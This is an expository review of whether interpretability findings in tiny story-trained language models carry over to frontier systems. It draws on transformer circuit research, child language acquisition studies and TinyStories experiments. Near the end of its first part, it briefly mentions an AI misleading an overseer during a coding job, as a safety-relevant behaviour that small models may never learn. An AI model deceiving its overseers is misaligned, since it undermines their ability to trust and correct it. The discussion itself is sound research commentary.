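# Do mechanisms found in small simplified-language models transfer to frontier systems?

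## The argument from small models to large ones

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by working out its internal computation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares this to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code. Much of this research uses very small language models, some trained only on simple children's stories. Researchers can analyze such a model almost completely. The systems that people worry about are enormously larger, and researchers hope that what they find in small models also holds in large ones.

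That hope rests on several claims that can fail separately. Stating them takes a little vocabulary.

### What happens inside a transformer

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary: how likely each one is to come next. In pretraining, developers run the model over a large body of text and repeatedly adjust its parameters (the numbers that fix what it computes) so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. Almost all large language models are transformers, a design that keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each position in the text and updates it layer by layer. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, write the update at layer l as

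h(l) = h(l − 1) + a(l) + f(l)

where h is the vector at one position, a is what the layer's attention heads add to it, and f is what the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) adds. Nothing in the formula replaces the old vector. Elhage and colleagues call the running total the residual stream, and whatever an early layer puts into it stays available to every later layer unless some layer cancels it. After the last layer, one more matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, called a logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

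Attention heads are the only part of a standard transformer that moves information between positions. To update a position, a head computes a query vector for it. The head also computes a key vector and a value vector for that position and each earlier one. The larger the dot product of a position's key with the query, the more weight, or attention, that position gets. The head then averages the value vectors using these weights and adds the result to the residual stream at the position being updated. Where a head attends and what it copies therefore depend on separate matrices, so researchers can study them independently.

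An MLP neuron works within a single position. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers there, applies a non-linear function, and adds a multiple of a fixed vector back to those numbers. Elhage and colleagues left MLP layers out of most of their toy models, partly because they had had much less success understanding these layers, and they called the omission a major weakness of their work.

### The induction head

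The best-known mechanism from this research is the induction head, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. If a story runs "Mia Fox ran. Mia", the text has the form [A][B] … [A], and a sensible guess for the next token is [B], here "Fox".

Two attention heads in different layers produce that guess. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one just before it and copies that token's identity forward. The vector at "Fox" then encodes both "Fox" and the token before it, "Mia". The induction head is in a later layer. Its query at the final "Mia" encodes "Mia", and its key at each position encodes the preceding token. The key at "Fox" matches the query, so the head attends to "Fox", copies its identity, and raises the logit for "Fox".

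Elhage and colleagues explain that the mechanism works because the keys are shifted by one token. This is also why a standard transformer needs two layers to implement it. A single head computes its attention score from only two positions, the one it attends from and the one it attends to. The score cannot depend on the token before the one it attends to unless an earlier head has copied information from that token into the attended position.

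Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) tested this reasoning in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* by changing the architecture. They gave each head a trainable parameter that blended every key with the key one position back, so the model no longer needed an earlier layer to make that shift. Their ordinary one-layer models had hardly improved at using earlier text to predict later text. With the blended keys, one-layer models did improve, and deeper models improved earlier in training than before. The rule also works for any A and B, so induction heads can continue a repeated sequence of random tokens, which a memorised list of common phrases could not do.

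### Features, circuits and how to check them

The two heads form a circuit, a small part of a network that is enough to produce a given behaviour. The term comes from work on image recognition. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) defined a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (the numbers it computes on a given input). In an example from Rai and colleagues, the token "dog" may activate features such as "animal", "pet" and "has four legs". Later researchers extended the term "circuit" to cover connections between whole attention heads and MLP layers.

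Individual neurons are an unreliable guide to features. Olah and colleagues found one neuron in an image network that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, with no common property behind the three. Networks seem to store more features than they have neurons, as overlapping directions, which goes by the name of superposition. A sparse autoencoder is the usual tool for pulling the features apart. It is a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned set:

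x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here x is the activation vector, b is a constant, each d is a learned direction, and each f is the strength of a direction. For any one input, nearly all the strengths are zero. A researcher infers what a direction represents from the texts on which its strength is high.

Researchers can test claims about a circuit by intervening on the network rather than only observing it. The simplest intervention is ablation, which removes a component while the model runs and measures how the output changes. The crudest method is to set the component's output to zero. Rai and colleagues warn that this may push the model into a state that never occurred in training, so that performance drops for reasons unrelated to what the component does. Replacing the output with its average has a milder version of the same problem. For example, if a component's real activations lie on a circle,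 their average lies at the centre, where no real activation falls.

Activation patching avoids this by swapping in activations from a different real input. Rai and colleagues illustrate it with two prompts: "The capital city of France is", for which the model predicts "Paris", and "The capital city of Italy is", for which it predicts "Rome". After storing the activations from both runs, the experimenter can rerun the France prompt with one component's activation taken from the Italy run. If "Paris" loses much of its lead over "Rome", the component was necessary. The experimenter can also rerun the Italy prompt with that component's activation taken from the France run. If this restores "Paris", the component is at least partly sufficient. The usual measure is the difference between the two logits, which doesn't change when a component raises both equally.

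The test for a whole circuit is stricter. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, use the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which a competent model completes with "Mary". They leave the proposed circuit unchanged and overwrite the connections outside it with activations from a version of the sentence in which Mary gives the drink. If the model still produces "Mary", the circuit is faithful. They search for the smallest circuit that keeps at least 80 per cent of the full model's performance while using at most 5 per cent of its connections. Passing is good evidence that the circuit is sufficient, but it is harder to establish that the circuit contains everything relevant, and they say that no definitive check exists.

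### How far apart the two kinds of model are

Simplified-language models, such as those trained on the synthetic story collection TinyStories, have roughly 1 to 35 million parameters and learn from a few hundred million words. *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes a large model in unusual detail. The larger of its two versions has 1.6 trillion parameters, about 46,000 times as many as the largest story models, and learned from 33 trillion tokens, on the order of a hundred thousand times as much text. Its developers estimate that it trailed the leading models by about three to six months in reasoning, so these ratios slightly understate the gap between story models and frontier systems.

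Size is the easy part of the comparison. In place of one MLP per layer, DeepSeek-V4 has a mixture of experts: many MLPs side by side, of which the model uses only a few for any given token. That is how it gets by with 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion. Most leading open-weight systems (those whose parameters anyone may download) now use the design, according to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026). The residual stream differs as well. *DeepSeek-V4* replaces the single running total with several parallel streams, updated by

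X(l + 1) = B·X(l) + C·F(A·X(l))

where F is the layer, A and C control what goes into it and how its output comes back, and B mixes the streams with one another at every step. Old content no longer simply carries over as it does in the formula that the small-model work relies on.

Its attention also differs. To handle contexts of a million tokens, the model compresses the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into shared entries and keeps uncompressed ones only for a short stretch of recent text. The induction head in the Mia Fox example needs a separate key for each token. The model may well have some form of induction, but over long distances that induction could not work exactly as the two-layer account describes.

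The large model also went through further training after pretraining, which a story model does not. Its developers made separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work. They trained each specialist first on selected examples and then with reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring ones more likely. Finally, they trained a single model to imitate all the specialists.

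The story models' training data is much closer in quantity to the language a young child receives than to the training data of a frontier system (one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time). *Baby Scale* (Feng, Tan and Frank, 2026) puts the language a child receives in early development at 10⁷ to 10⁸ words, and the training sets of large models at 10¹² to 10¹³. The story models train on a few hundred million words, which is several times more than the upper figure for a child but thousands of times less than the lower figure for a large model.

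Safety is the main reason to try to apply findings from small models to large ones. People who build and use large models keep discovering things these models can do, some of them harmful, years after training. Elhage and colleagues propose reverse engineering as a way to find such problems systematically and perhaps to anticipate them. A ten-million-parameter model that writes stories doesn't raise the same concern, but something like full understanding has mainly been feasible in small models. Even in one-layer models without MLPs, where Elhage and colleagues write that no algorithmic mystery remains, the resulting tables of weights are far too big for anyone to hold in mind.

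The evidence weakens quickly as models get larger. Olsson and colleagues asked whether induction heads produce most in-context learning, which they define as the improvement in a model's predictions as it gets more preceding text. For small attention-only models, they rated their evidence strong and causal, since removing the induction heads removed almost all of the effect. For large models, they rated it medium and correlational, and they had no ablations for their full-scale models. This was partly because larger models have more heads to remove and need more compute for each run. They estimated that the total compute grows as the number of parameters to the power 1.33, so testing a model a thousand times larger head by head takes about ten thousand times as much compute.

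That was in 2022, and faster approximations have appeared since. One of them, attribution patching, estimates the importance of every component from two forward passes and one backward pass. Tigges and colleagues used a related fast method, but still skipped the search for circuits in their two largest models because of the computation it would have taken. Those models have 6.9 and 12 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V4.

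### Universality and the four premises

The idea that findings might carry over between models is older than the story models. In 2020, Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, that "analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks," as the last of three claims they called speculative. Their evidence came from image networks, and they described it as anecdotal. Neurons that detect curves, and others that detect a boundary between fine and coarse detail, had turned up in several networks of different design, and a couple of such features also appeared in networks trained on a different set of images. The researchers could not tell whether these simple features were the rule or the exception. They thought better evidence would first show that the same features, not just correlated ones, form in many models, and then that the same pattern of weights connects them.

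They wrote that whether universality holds "determines what form of circuits research makes sense". If it held in its strongest form, researchers could compile a kind of periodic table of features and look for its entries in each new network. If it were mostly false, they would have to pick a handful of socially important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. Rai and colleagues make a similar point about language models, where so many of the findings come from toy networks. Without universality, researchers would have to start again on each task for every new model.

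The inference from a story model to a frontier system does not require full universality, since a single circuit could carry over even if most did not. But it also depends on what reinforcement learning does to a circuit and how much of a large model's behaviour a shared circuit would explain, neither of which the 2020 hypothesis addresses. For one particular mechanism found in a small model, the inference needs four premises.

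1. *Coverage.* The simplified text poses the problem that the mechanism solves. This fails if the stories pose only an easier relative of the problem, which a cruder mechanism handles just as well.
2. *Convergence.* Separately trained models arrive at the same solution to that problem. They may not, if several different computations predict the text equally well and accidents of training decide between them.
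3. *Persistence.* The solution survives growth in size and data, a change of architecture and later training. A larger model might have room for a better method and abandon the old one.
4. *Explanatory share.* In the large model the mechanism accounts for much of the behaviour in question. It could instead be present and intact while other parts of the network do most of the work.

If all four hold, we can learn how the frontier system produces the behaviour by studying the mechanism in the small model. If the first three hold but explanatory share does not, we can conclude only that the large model contains the mechanism somewhere. Olsson and colleagues made this distinction by rating separately whether induction heads contribute something to in-context learning and whether they contribute most of it. For large models, only the first claim had any mechanistic support.

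Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, treats generalization as a sampling problem, in which a researcher examines one model to draw conclusions about a population of others. Trott describes a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, any of which could make mechanisms differ. Comparing two training runs that differ only in their random starting point tests only the convergence premise. Going from a story model to DeepSeek-V4 changes the architecture, starting point and data together, and also adds later training.

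The argument needs all four premises, so moderate confidence in each leaves much less confidence in the conclusion. Someone who gives coverage a probability of 0.8, and each further premise 0.8 assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about 0.41.

The coverage premise may be weaker than it looks. If a mechanism formed in a small model, it must have helped the model predict the stories somehow, but it may work only because the stories are simple. If every story has one girl and one boy, for example, a model can work out who "she" is from gender alone, and a circuit that does this is little evidence of how a frontier system handles a paragraph with three women in it. Premises about a mechanism already found also leave out the mechanisms that a small model had no occasion to form, and these may matter most for safety. Children's stories do contain characters who lie, but predicting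 the next word of a fox's fib is very different from misleading an overseer in the middle of a coding job.

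## What simplified speech does and does not teach children

Developmental psychologists studied what simple language can teach long before anyone trained a model on stories. In the 1960s, Noam Chomsky and other linguists assumed that children hear a random sample of adult speech, including stutters and tangled sentences. They took the fact that children learn to speak anyway as evidence that infants are largely preprogrammed to learn language. Snow (1972) tested the assumption about what children hear in *Mothers' Speech to Children Learning Language* by recording what mothers say to them.

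### How mothers simplify

Snow recorded 42 women, all college graduates, over three experiments. In the first, 24 mothers made up a story about a picture, described how to sort some toys, and explained a physical phenomenon. Each did this for a two-year-old and a ten-year-old in the room, and also into a tape recorder as if a child of each age were listening. Mothers who had a two-year-old of their own averaged 7.8 words per utterance to the younger children and 11.4 to the older ones. They also used about half as many subordinate clauses and compound verbs with the younger children. Mothers in general repeated whole sentences about four times as often to two-year-olds as to ten-year-olds.

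The children themselves prompted much of this simplification. When the mothers recorded speech for an absent child, their sentences for a two-year-old were not significantly simpler than their sentences for a ten-year-old. In the second experiment, 12 mothers described blocks and block patterns to their own two-year-olds. They did not simplify their speech when the task was harder, and on a few measures it became more complex. Snow concluded that the mothers were responding to the child's limited language, not to the child's trouble with the task. In the third experiment, six women with no children recorded instructions for an absent two-year-old and spoke much as the mothers had in the same situation.

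Simplified speech removes some problems from the input. The mothers used fewer third-person pronouns with two-year-olds and tended to repeat the noun instead. Snow thought this helped, because the child did not have to work out who "she" was. But it is also a reason to doubt the coverage premise, because a learner who rarely hears pronouns gets little practice at resolving them. Sentences with clauses nested inside clauses, such as "The rat that the cat that the dog worried killed ate the malt", never occurred in speech to two-year-olds.

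### The dispute over "motherese"

Snow measured what mothers said but not what their children learned from it. Still, Snow thought the speech seemed well designed as a set of "language lessons". The idea that the special properties of this speech help cause learning became known as the motherese hypothesis. Gleitman, Newport and Gleitman (1984), in *The current status of the motherese hypothesis*, separate a strong version from a weak one. In the strong version, children need the restricted speech to learn. In the weak version, children learn faster and make fewer errors the more a caretaker restricts the types and contents of sentences.

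Researchers could hardly assign mothers to ways of talking, so they mostly recorded mothers and children, came back some months later, and looked for correlations between the mothers' speech and the children's language growth. But children also influence how their mothers talk. Younger children's language grows faster, and mothers simplify more for them, so simple speech would go with fast growth even if it had no effect. Gleitman and colleagues compare this with the angle at which a mother looks down at her child. The angle is steeper for smaller children, who also grow faster, but it doesn't cause their growth.

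A little arithmetic shows how large this illusion can be. If simplicity of speech and speed of growth each correlate at −0.7 with the child's age, and nothing else connects them, they will correlate with each other at (−0.7) × (−0.7) = 0.49. The usual remedy is a partial correlation, which subtracts the part that age accounts for:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz)·r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

Here x is the mother's speech, y is the child's growth, and z is the child's age. In the example, the numerator is 0.49 − 0.49 = 0, so the correlation disappears.

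Newport, Gleitman and Gleitman (1977), in *Mother, I'd rather do it myself*, applied this method to 15 mothers and their children, aged between one and a little over two. They visited each family twice, six months apart, and controlled for the child's age and language at the first visit. They found few effects, and nothing they measured in the mothers' speech reliably predicted growth in the children's use of nouns and verbs. The clearest result was that children's use of auxiliary verbs such as "can" and "will" grew faster when their mothers asked more yes/no questions (r = 0.88). The auxiliary comes first in these questions and is usually stressed, so a small child is most likely to notice it there.

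Furrow, Nelson and Benedict (1979), in *Mothers' speech to children and syntactic development*, thought that the age range had hidden other effects. If some feature of speech helps at 18 months and does nothing at 27, a sample that mixes the two ages may show no effect. They followed seven firstborn children from 18 to 27 months. Because the children were the same age and nearly all at the one-word stage when the study began, they used unadjusted correlations. These favoured motherese, in that mothers who used shorter utterances and fewer pronouns had children whose language was more advanced nine months later.

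Gleitman and colleagues accepted the objection about age but not the new findings. The seven children said about equally little, but they differed in how much they understood, and one already produced longer utterances than the rest. Some of the correlations were also hard to interpret as teaching. For instance, the more verbs a mother used, the fewer verbs her child used later.

So they went back to the 1977 recordings and picked out two narrow age groups of six children each, one of 18 to 21 months and the other of 24 to 25 months. They kept a correlation only if it held in each half of the transcripts separately. Nearly all the correlations that survived were in the younger group. In that group, children's use of auxiliaries grew faster when their mothers used more clauses per utterance (r = 0.90), the opposite of what the motherese hypothesis predicts.

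Six children are weak evidence, however. The reanalysis computed 55 correlations in each group, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold one would expect two or three to look significant by chance. One that did was a correlation of 0.99 between how unintelligible a mother was and how fast her child's use of verbs grew, which Gleitman and colleagues themselves call garbage. The finding about complex speech could also be due to chance. Unlike the unintelligibility result, though, it has a possible explanation, because simple sentences fit many candidate rules and a child may need complicated ones to rule out the wrong rules (yes/no questions are the standard example). The safest reading of the exchange is that neither side had shown how simple speech affects children's grammar.

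### Complex sentences, and when they come

Later studies of older children gave more support to the idea that complex input helps. Huttenlocher, Vasilyeva and colleagues (2002) found that children differ a good deal in their mastery of sentences with more than one clause, and that these differences correlate with the proportion of such sentences in their parents' speech. Heredity could explain the correlation, because parents also pass on their genes. A second study therefore examined preschool teachers, who are not related to their pupils. Over a year, children's syntax grew more in classes where the teacher's speech was more complex. The growth was about twice as great as in classes whose teachers seldom used complex sentences, according to the University of Chicago's student newspaper, the Chicago Maroon. The teacher study rules out heredity as the explanation, but other explanations remain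 because families choose their preschools.

Timing turns out to matter as well. Silvey, Demir-Lira and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Time-Varying Parent Input on Children's Language Outcomes Differ for Vocabulary*, used recordings of 64 families around Chicago, whom researchers had filmed at home for 90 minutes every four months. They took the parents' speech when the child was 14 months old and again at 30 months, and related both to tests around the start of school:

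Y = α + δ₁Z₁ + δ₂Z₂ + e

Y is the child's score, Z₁ and Z₂ are the parents' speech at the earlier and later age, and the two δs are the effects to estimate. Parents adjust their speech to how well their child already talks, the same problem that arose with the mother's gaze. To address this, Silvey and colleagues gave more weight to children whose parents' speech differed from what the family's background and the child's earlier language would predict. If the measured background captures everything relevant, the weighted sample behaves as though someone had assigned the parents' speech at random. That is a strong assumption, but they also checked how far a plausible unmeasured factor could shift the results and found that it would not reverse them.

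For vocabulary, the simplest model that fitted the data linked parents' use of more varied words to higher scores equally at 14 and 30 months. For syntax, each extra clause per hundred sentences at 14 months went with a score 0.24 points lower, while each extra clause at 30 months went with a score 0.22 points higher. If two parents both start at 108 clauses per hundred sentences, and one reaches 112 by 30 months while the other reaches 121, the model predicts scores of 10.5 and 12.4 for their children, a gap of 0.63 standard deviations.

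The children with the best predicted syntax had parents whose speech began simple and then became more complex. Silvey and colleagues warn against concluding that complex speech harms babies, because hardly any parent in the sample moved from complex to simple. Their syntax test also depended on memory as well as grammar, because it asked children to repeat increasingly long sentences. Even so, this result is more consistent with the earlier ones than either slogan from the motherese dispute is. Simple speech may help children at first but serve them poorly if it never becomes more complex. The text a model gets from the TinyStories collection is as simple at the end of training as at the start.

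The amount of speech children hear is harder to separate from its variety. In the Chicago recordings, the number of different words a parent used and the total number of words correlated at about 0.9, so no analysis of those families could tell which mattered more. The 2020 review *Analyzing input quality along three dimensions* reports that studies often find quality matters more than quantity. The home recordings in *Does age moderate the influence of early life language experiences?* did not support the popular idea that quantity matters first and diversity later. Adult speech was associated with some of the children's outcomes, and its quantity accounted for 8 per cent of the variation in their cognitive scores, but these associations did not change with age.

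Hearing complex sentences may also help children learn words. In *Exploring the relations between teachers high quality language features*, teachers' complex syntax predicted how much vocabulary children learned, and it was the only predictor left once the analysis also included how much the teachers talked about concepts. *Why does parental language input style predict child language development?* describes the links between how parents speak and children's language development as generally weak to moderate, and twin researchers have good reason to ask how much of these links comes from genes that parents and children share.

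### Children who go beyond their input

All of these studies compare children who heard plenty of language. Some deaf children have had very little language input, and what they do with it shows how much a child can contribute to language learning.

Most deaf children have hearing parents. If the parents do not sign and the child cannot make out speech, the child has almost no usable language to learn from. The psychologist Susan Goldin-Meadow found that such children invent gesture systems, called homesign, to communicate with their families. In *Spontaneous Sign Systems Created by Deaf Children in Two Cultures* (1998), Goldin-Meadow and Mylander compared these children in the United States and Taiwan. In both places the children put their gestures in consistent orders, left out the same kinds of element, and combined several propositions in one sentence. Their parents gestured while talking,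 but the children had introduced the sentence structure themselves.

Homesign also lacks some parts of language. Reviewing early work with Goldin-Meadow and Heidi Feldman, Gleitman and colleagues note that the children's sentences developed an appropriate structure of who does what to whom at the normal ages, but grammatical function words and endings did not seem to appear. The 1977 study had found that mothers made a difference to these same parts of language. Children seem to supply some parts of a language with almost no help and to need input for others.

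A child with poor input may still do much better than the people who provide it. Singleton and Newport (2004), in *When Learners Surpass Their Models*, studied a deaf boy they call Simon, who learned American Sign Language from deaf parents. His parents had learned the language late and used its grammatical markings inconsistently, as late learners usually do. When Simon was seven, the researchers asked him to describe short films of moving objects and compared his signs with those of his parents and of eight children who had learned from native signers. Simon was far more consistent than either parent and did as well as the eight children on most of the markings. This is only one child, but his case is hard to explain as imitation.

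Hudson Kam and Newport (2005), in *Regularizing Unpredictable Variation*, reproduced the situation in the laboratory. They taught people a small artificial language in which a word similar to "the" accompanied nouns only some of the time, with no rule governing when. Adults who learned this language used the word about as often as they had heard it. Many of the children made it regular, some by using it every time and others by dropping it completely. Children can therefore regularise inconsistent input without recovering the correct grammar from it. Simon's parents used the right form more often than any particular wrong one, so a child who favoured the most common form would end up with the right one.

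### Starting small

In principle a learner's limitations could do the same work as simplified speech. Elman (1993), in *Learning and Development in Neural Networks*, tested this on a simple recurrent network, a much older design than the transformer. It reads a sentence one word at a time and predicts the next word, using an internal state that it updates at each step:

h(t) = σ(W·x(t) + U·h(t − 1))

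The vector x(t) encodes the current word, W and U are matrices that the network learns, and σ is a function that maps each number into a fixed range. The previous state h(t − 1) is the network's only memory of the sentence so far. Elman's artificial language had verbs that agreed with their subjects, sometimes across a relative clause, as in "boys who chase the dog run". To predict "run" and not "runs", the network has to retain information about "boys" and match the verb to it instead of to "dog".

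The network failed when it was trained on the full language from the start. It succeeded when Elman began with only simple sentences and raised the share of complex ones in stages. It also succeeded on the full language when Elman wiped its memory every three or four words at first and then lengthened the interval. A network with such a short memory can learn only from short stretches of text, so the complex sentences in its input have little effect on it. Many readers took this as support for Newport's proposal that children learn languages better than adults partly because they can hold less in mind.

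In *Language Acquisition in the Absence of Explicit Negative Evidence*, Rohde and Plaut (1999) could not reproduce the benefit of starting with simple sentences. Their networks learned a similar language well from the full mixture. When they made the language more like English by restricting which nouns could go with which verbs, a simple start made the results worse. These restrictions give the network extra clues about which noun belongs to a distant verb, but a network that sees no relative clauses at first can't learn from those clues until later. Rohde and Plaut suspected that Elman's network had failed on the full language because its connection weights started too close to zero, a detail of the set-up unrelated to childhood. Their result removes the best computational argument for Newport's proposal about children, though it doesn't refute the proposal itself.

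### What the input contains and what the learner adds

Elman succeeded by changing the text, and got much the same outcome by keeping the text fixed and changing the learner. What a learner ends up knowing depends on both. If a child masters a construction after hearing only simple speech, that is evidence that the speech was enough for a learner with a child's dispositions, but not that the same words would be enough for a transformer.

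The transcript also leaves out what the child could see. Mothers mostly talk to small children about things in view, so a two-year-old who hears "the red truck" can usually see a red truck. A model trained on the transcript gets only the words. It may have advantages the child lacks, such as exact access to every earlier word in its context, and these could lead it to a different solution from the child's.

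Children and language models might respond very differently to inconsistent input. Suppose that a word appears after nouns 60 per cent of the time, at random, as in a language like Hudson Kam and Newport's. If a language model gives the word a probability of p, its average pretraining loss is −0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = 0.6. Pretraining therefore pushes the model towards matching the frequency, as the adults did, and away from the rules that many of the children made up. But someone who always took the model's most likely next word would see perfectly regular output, and could easily mistake it for evidence of such a rule.

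## What language models learn from children's language and simple stories

In a method called controlled rearing, researchers train copies of one language model on different texts and give every copy the same tests. This approximates raising the same child twice on two kinds of speech, which is impossible. For the coverage premise, failures are easier to interpret than successes. A model that can't do something has no working mechanism for it that could carry over to a larger model, but a success may still come from a cruder mechanism.

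### How TinyStories was made

In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) investigated why small models trained on broad collections of text wrote so badly. At the time, such models, with about 125 million parameters, could rarely stay coherent for more than a few words. Coherent English might require a bigger model, or small models might use most of their capacity on the enormous range of facts and subjects in the text and have little left for the language itself. To find out, Eldan and Li had two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, write a corpus with ordinary grammar but a very narrow range of facts and subjects.

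A model given the same request thousands of times tends to write the same few stories. Eldan and Li therefore collected about 1,500 words that a child of three or four would know, and for each story they randomly drew a verb, a noun and an adjective, along with features such as a plot twist or a moral. One prompt asked for "decorate", "thunder" and "ancient", some dialogue and a bad ending. GPT-3.5 wrote about a girl who decorates her room in an ancient house until a thunderstorm brings down the roof. The TinyStories-Instruct variant puts instructions before each story, such as a list of words to include or a short summary of the plot.

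For the main evaluation, they gave each trained model about 50 story openings and sampled ten continuations of each. GPT-4 then marked the continuations out of ten for grammar, creativity and consistency with the opening. It also marked how well models trained on TinyStories-Instruct followed their instructions. The models varied in width (the length of the vector at each position) and in depth (the number of layers). These are some of the scores:

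| Width | Layers | Grammar | Consistency | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12 | 6.19 | 4.75 | 4.34 |
| 128 | 12 | 7.25 | 7.20 | 6.94 |
| 256 | 2 | 7.50 | 7.20 | 7.23 |
| 256 | 12 | 7.80 | 8.38 | 7.68 |
| 768 | 1 | 7.35 | 7.25 | 5.81 |
| 768 | 2 | 8.01 | 8.42 | 7.97 |
| 768 | 8 | 8.62 | 9.34 | 8.36 |
| GPT-4 | | 8.75 | 9.93 | 9.31 |

Models can learn grammar at a smaller size than they need for consistency. A model with a width of 256 and two layers reaches 86 per cent of GPT-4's grammar score but only 73 per cent of its consistency score. Consistency improves sharply when the width goes from 64 to 128, and keeps improving as width and the number of layers increase. Grammar also levels off earlier in training than consistency and creativity do.

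The effect of depth is clearest in a comparison of the two-layer model of width 256 with the one-layer model of width 768. They score nearly the same on grammar and consistency, but the one-layer model scores 1.4 points lower on following instructions. Eldan and Li suggest that following instructions depends heavily on attention across the whole text. The gap is also consistent with the argument that a standard transformer needs two layers to form an induction head. However, scores for finished stories can't show whether the two-layer models contain induction heads.

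These scores have weaknesses, partly because GPT-4 helped write the training stories and then graded the models trained on them. The comparison with general models is also uneven. GPT-2 large, with 774 million parameters, scored only 6.43 for grammar, but it was trained on web pages and tested on continuing children's stories.

Eldan and Li also wrote short prompts to test models' factual knowledge, reasoning and ability to track context. Factual knowledge seemed to depend more on a model's width, and tracking context more on its depth. In one prompt, Anne has candy in her left pocket and chocolate in her right, and her mother asks what is in the left one. Models with 8.3 million parameters and eight layers answered correctly, while a one-layer model with 21 million parameters had Anne reply that she found it in her pocket.

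It is hard to tell from such prompts how a model reaches its answer. In another prompt, Jack's mother is out, his father is at home, and Jack comes in and says hello to someone. Three of the eight-layer models, the smallest with 2.5 million parameters, wrote "his father". The four-layer model with 33 million parameters, which got most of the other reasoning prompts right, had Jack greet his mother. The prompt mentions the father last, so a model could answer correctly by repeating the most recent parent without working out who was at home.

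### Heads and neurons in story models

Eldan and Li thought their models would also be easier to interpret. They examined where each of the 16 attention heads in a one-layer model attended in one short story about Lucy and Tom looking for a banana in the park. Some heads attended a fixed distance back, and the distance varied by head. Others attended according to content. In one head, "the" and "a" attended to "banana"; in another, they attended to "park"; and in a third, most words attended to the children's names.

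A head's attention pattern doesn't show how much the head affects the output, even in a one-layer model, where no later head can rework what it copies. For example, the "banana" head also attended to "banana" from the "the" in "the park", where the model correctly wrote "park" next, so other parts of the model must have outweighed the head. Ablating the head would have measured its contribution, but Eldan and Li examined only attention patterns.

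"TinyStories" studied neurons by running a model with one million parameters on 20 stories, about 8,000 tokens, and listing the tokens that activated each neuron most. It examined the first two neurons in the next-to-last layer, which amounts to a random choice because the numbering of neurons is arbitrary. One responded to pronouns acting as the subject of a sentence, and the other to verbs describing the action. The neuron with the highest activation anywhere in the model responded where a story introduced its main character. Two neurons from GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, showed no apparent role.

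Eldan and Li call this preliminary evidence, and it covers only a handful of neurons. The models compared also differ in both size and training text. If a neuron in GPT-2 XL responds mainly to legal terms, for example, its strongest activations on 20 children's stories would look like noise. The narrow training text may also make the small model's neurons easier to interpret, because a network with fewer features to store has less need for superposition. In that case, large models would lack the property that makes story models easy to interpret.

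### Corpus habits in the weights

In *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories*, Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues (2025) found TinyStories very formulaic. "Once upon a time" appears in 59 per cent of the stories, "there was a little" in 28 per cent and "a little girl named" in 17 per cent. The researchers made a replacement, SimpleStories, with about two million stories each in English and Japanese. Their prompts specified a theme, topic, style and narrative device, as well as the part of speech and first letter of the opening word. They included themes such as betrayal, deception and long-term thinking so that the dataset could be used to study concepts relevant to alignment. The most common four-word phrase in the English stories, "took a deep breath", appears in 7.5 per cent of them.

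They then checked whether the formulas had affected what a model learned. For this they trained two one-layer models, one on each corpus, with a kind of MLP that is unusually easy to analyse. Each neuron in this bilinear MLP multiplies two weighted sums of the same input:

neuron(x) = (w·x)(v·x)

Multiplying this out leaves only products of pairs of inputs, so a researcher can calculate from the weights alone how strongly each pair of input tokens promotes each output token. If the researcher also ignores attention, a token can pair only with itself, and the result is a table of about ten million entries showing how strongly each current token promotes each next token.

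In the TinyStories model, the largest entry in the table linked the marker at the start of a text to "once". The link from "once" to "upon" ranked 70th. Between 6 and 10 per cent of the outliers involved stray characters, probably from an encoding error in the corpus. Many of the other large entries linked pieces of words that the tokenizer had split, such as "decor" and "ations". The SimpleStories model also had many of these among its largest entries, but far fewer links between whole words.

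The table leaves out attention, and therefore any circuit that moves information between words. Still, it shows that some of a small model's strongest weights reflect recurring patterns in its corpus. Suppose a researcher finds a head that attends from a pronoun to the main character's name. In TinyStories, that name very often follows "a little girl named" near the beginning. The head might identify the character using information from the rest of the story, or it might attend to whichever word follows "named". Both methods would work well on TinyStories, but only the first would be much use on newspaper text.

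Retraining on SimpleStories is an easy first check, since a circuit that depends on the opening formula should not form there. The check is incomplete because SimpleStories is formulaic too. Finke and colleagues listed the hundred most common six-word patterns of parts of speech in each corpus. Every TinyStories story and 89 per cent of SimpleStories stories contained at least one pattern from their own corpus's list.

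The tokenizer also matters. Replacing GPT-2's tokenizer with one made for the corpus raised the larger SimpleStories model's coherence score by 27 points out of 100. The scores came from GPT-4o-mini, which had also written the stories. The way a tokenizer splits words also determines which pieces a model must learn to rejoin, and this will affect the circuits it forms.

### Minimal pairs and word frequency

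Most controlled-rearing studies test grammar with minimal pairs, which are two sentences that differ in one respect, so that one is grammatical and the other isn't. For a model that predicts the next word, the researcher adds up the log-probability of every word in each sentence,

log P(sentence) = log P(w₁) + log P(w₂ | w₁) + … + log P(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

and counts the pair as correct if the grammatical sentence has the higher total. Guessing gives 50 per cent. BLiMP, the standard test for English, has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. Zorro is a smaller test that uses words likely to occur in speech to children.

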